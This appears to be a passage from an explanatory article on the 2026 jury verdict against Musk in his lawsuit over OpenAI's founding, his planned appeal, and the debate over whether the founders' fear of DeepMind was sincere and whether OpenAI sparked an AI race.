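The judge dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the breach. Musk had asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company. The judge was holding a hearing on those remedies when the jury's note arrived.

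*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit for Musk's claims as three years. He filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the claims were too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. The correspondence could therefore hurt his case even where it supported his account of the founding. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the new company in 2018, Musk saw the announcement in 2019, and in 2020 he complained in public that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody outside it knows which documents influenced the verdict.

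A text conversation from October 2022 shows how awkward the timing was for both sides. Musk had complained to Altman about OpenAI's direction. After having Zilis read a draft, Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him shares when it set up the company. The apology suggests that something had changed for the worse recently enough to fall within the time limit, but the reminder suggests that Musk had known about the company for more than three years.

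The jury decided only a question of timing, but both sides claimed more than that afterwards. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had without question enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!", as The Decoder reports. No court has decided whether there was a charity to steal or whether Musk sued to hurt a competitor.

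### The appeal

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In mid-June, his lawyers were still saying they would appeal (The Next Web, 2026). As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a decision, and it was unclear whether Musk had filed the appeal.

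His appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Goldman reports that the judge regarded the timing as a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Even if he won, the case would probably just go back to Oakland, where another jury would have to read the letters.

Musk's companies have brought two other cases against OpenAI that are easy to confuse with this one, though neither is about the promises of 2015. In August 2026 his AI company xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to revive a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of taking xAI's trade secrets by hiring its engineers, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). In March 2027 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear a claim by two of his companies that OpenAI conspired with Apple to monopolise the market for chatbots. Apple settled in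 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

### Did Musk mean it?

Savitt's remark raises the question of whether Musk was afraid of DeepMind or whether the fear was a way to get control of OpenAI, and the letters contain part of the answer.

One test is whether he expressed the same alarm to people who had nothing to give him. If he had invented it for the negotiations, it should first appear when they began in the summer of 2017 and be missing from his other correspondence.

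| Date | Audience | What Musk said | What he could gain from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Brockman and Altman | DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" | Better recruits, whom he would help to pay |
| December 2016 | Colleagues at Neuralink | OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" | More urgency at Neuralink, perhaps |
| 31 January 2018 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" | A different OpenAI, or its staff for Tesla |
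| November 2018 | Gabe Newell of Valve | He had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight | Nothing obvious |
| 26 December 2018 | Sutskever and Brockman, with Altman copied | OpenAI's chance was 0%, "Not 1%" | A change of course, or possibly recruits |

Musk's fear of Google and DeepMind passes this test, because he expressed it strongly a year and a half before anyone discussed control of a company and repeated it to people who had no say over OpenAI. The Decoder (2024) concluded from the first batch of court emails that this fear had motivated him from the start. Some of the best evidence comes from his opponents. Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and OpenAI's pleading describes DeepMind as the subject of the 2015 dinner.

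Musk's wording, though, changed with his audience. He wrote to Newell and colleagues at Neuralink that he was concerned and had lost confidence, but he told the people he wanted to persuade that OpenAI was certain to fail and put its chances at zero. He had also told them twice that it was wise to overestimate competitors. He probably believed OpenAI was losing and exaggerated how badly when that might help.

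Musk's actions are harder to reconcile with the idea that his first concern was DeepMind's lack of a serious rival. Someone with that concern would be expected to keep paying OpenAI, but he stopped his quarterly payments in August 2017, when he thought it was already too slow. He hired Karpathy away, and OpenAI says he also had some of its best engineers lent to Tesla that year and tried unsuccessfully to recruit more as he left. The remedies he pressed hardest in 2017 and early 2018 would also have put him in charge, first of a new company and then of OpenAI's work inside Tesla. But on 31 January 2018 he also named a bigger OpenAI, funded by donations, as one of two possible paths, and that December he urged it to raise billions without asking for any role himself.

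Musk's defenders can reply that he sincerely believed nobody else could raise the money or move fast enough, in which case weakening OpenAI to strengthen Tesla was part of the fight against Google. This is consistent with his letter to Newell, but it is also a convenient argument for Musk because it would justify almost anything he did to OpenAI.

Musk's later conduct can be read in the same two ways. OpenAI points out that he registered xAI on 9 March 2023 and on 22 March signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which only OpenAI had at the time. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up. But many researchers with no company to protect also signed the letter, and Musk had been calling AI dangerous for almost a decade.

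### The same test for the other three

Altman does worse than Musk on this test. Almost everything he is known to have written about DeepMind in these years went to Musk or Zilis, often with a request or a defence. He raised the danger of Google when he wanted Musk's support for a laboratory, and he reported the rumour of "massive counteroffers" in the email that asked for higher salaries. In his 2020 text about needing "many billions", he was defending the Microsoft deal.

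This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the published letters come from a lawsuit between Musk and Altman and so naturally include Altman's letters to Musk. The lawyers also made public Musk's letters to a games executive and to his colleagues at Neuralink, but there is no comparable set from Altman to people outside the dispute. Altman may have been just as worried in private. He published essays about the danger of superhuman machines early in 2015, before he wrote to Musk, though they expressed a fear of the technology and not of Google in particular.

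Brockman left the most revealing evidence, a diary in which he had no audience to manipulate. The passages that OpenAI and Musk's lawyers have published are about money, control and whether to stay with Musk, and contain little about Hassabis. If Brockman wrote the undated "gotta get there first" note, it shows him treating DeepMind as a competitor to beat rather than a future dictator. He wrote his harshest surviving remark about Hassabis to Musk, claiming that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI to upstage OpenAI. Brockman's rivalry therefore looks sincere, but there is little sign that he feared a dictatorship by Hassabis except when he was writing to Musk, who did.

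In the "AGI dictatorship" letter, Brockman and Sutskever used the fear of Hassabis as leverage against Musk. That doesn't mean the fear was insincere. They were risking their main source of money, which would have been a strange thing to do for a bluff.

Sutskever mentioned Hassabis least. When Hassabis criticised OpenAI's openness in 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the criticism had merit. He used Google's estimated 100,000 GPUs to argue for more hardware, but he would have wanted the hardware anyway. He seems to have worried about concentrated power in general, since he raised that concern against Musk in 2017 and against Altman in 2023, and doing so hurt him somewhat both times. By 2025 his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was using Google's chips and had reportedly taken money from Alphabet. He may have changed his mind over those eight years, but by then he evidently didn't think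 Google was too dangerous to deal with.

### Did OpenAI turn a field with one leader into a race?

Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the danger of AI to human survival was outside the scope of the trial, so the court could not examine whether the founders had been right to be afraid. Outside the court, people had been arguing for years about whether the founders' response to DeepMind made things worse.

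Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, is OpenAI's harshest critic on this point. He wrote on Twitter in 2021 that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. In his view, the few people who took AGI seriously had been starting to cooperate, and Musk turned AGI into a contest over who would own it. Scott Alexander, whose 2015 essay Hassabis had sent to Musk, made a similar complaint in 2022. He wrote that the people worried about AI safety had hoped to leave DeepMind alone to work slowly and without hype, and that OpenAI wrecked that plan.

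There was some cooperation for a rival laboratory to disrupt. The New York Times reported in 2023 that DeepMind's founders had demanded an ethics board when they sold the company to Google, and that Musk hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX headquarters in August 2015. Seven weeks earlier, he had agreed to Altman's plan for a competing laboratory. But one meeting of a board with no clear power over Google is weak evidence that DeepMind could have kept the field calm for a decade.

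Altman gave the main reply before OpenAI existed, when he wrote that nobody could stop AI. Several facts support him:

- Facebook set up its AI laboratory in 2013, and the Chinese company Baidu opened one in Silicon Valley in 2014.
- Google's own researchers published the transformer in 2017.
- Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, dated the start of a new class of very large training runs to late 2015. AlphaGo began it, and OpenAI had nothing to do with AlphaGo.

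OpenAI told the court that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as its first GPT, released two years earlier. The ratio is so large partly because the first GPT was a small experiment, and it doesn't show that OpenAI was leading the field. By OpenAI's own estimates, GPT-3 needed about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained in 2017.

The critics can answer that companies would have spent money on AI without OpenAI but wouldn't have raced to build AGI. Facebook and Baidu didn't describe themselves as building AGI, and in 2015 many researchers found the subject embarrassing. OpenAI made AGI a respectable goal and raised billions to pursue it. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI, so three of DeepMind's strongest American competitors trace back to Altman's six-sentence email.

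The best evidence that OpenAI sped things up comes from product releases. Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021 but kept it from the public. Google's managers declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Without OpenAI, Google might have waited much longer to release a chatbot.

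Another company might have provoked Google with a chatbot even if OpenAI had not. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021, frustrated that it wouldn't release a chatbot, and his company Character.AI opened one to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. It was popular but did not frighten Google into reorganising its laboratories.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, disagreed with both camps. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years, because its success led other laboratories to stop publishing and drew people and money away from every approach except large language models. The first reason is plausible, since Google's laboratories became more secretive. The second now looks weak, because systems built on language models have since proved famous open conjectures.

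Altman has also argued that an earlier start could be safer. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that if AGI comes soon, it should improve more gradually because there will be fewer spare computers for it to expand onto. That argument assumes that building AI early doesn't cause companies to build more computers. The assumption is hard to accept because OpenAI's success led companies to build enormous numbers of them.

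In February 2023, Altman turned the accusation back on Yudkowsky, who had warned about a race. Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

Other defenders accept that OpenAI made AI faster and think it was worth it, because a single leader would have been worse. That was Musk's position throughout. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research for years, has made the general case against concentration. He wrote in 2023 that it would be a catastrophe if a few companies controlled AI, and accused Altman and Amodei, as well as Hassabis, of lobbying for rules that would bring it about. LeCun also thinks fears of human extinction are overblown. For someone who sees little danger of a disaster, a faster race does almost no harm and provides a choice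 of suppliers. Yudkowsky expects an AI built in haste to kill everyone, so he has no reason to care which company owns it.

The choice between those positions depends on what DeepMind would have done with a long lead. Hassabis could have used it to go slowly, as Alexander hoped. But he worked for Google, which refused to let his laboratory leave, and Google's shareholders might not have paid for years of caution once there was a product to sell. Google held its chatbot back in 2021 and 2022, though probably more to protect its reputation and its search business than to prevent a disaster. By September 2026 Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Amodei all supported slowing down. A single leader would have needed only its owner's permission to do that, but several have to trust one another first, and these four men have spent much of the past decade explaining their distrust of one another.
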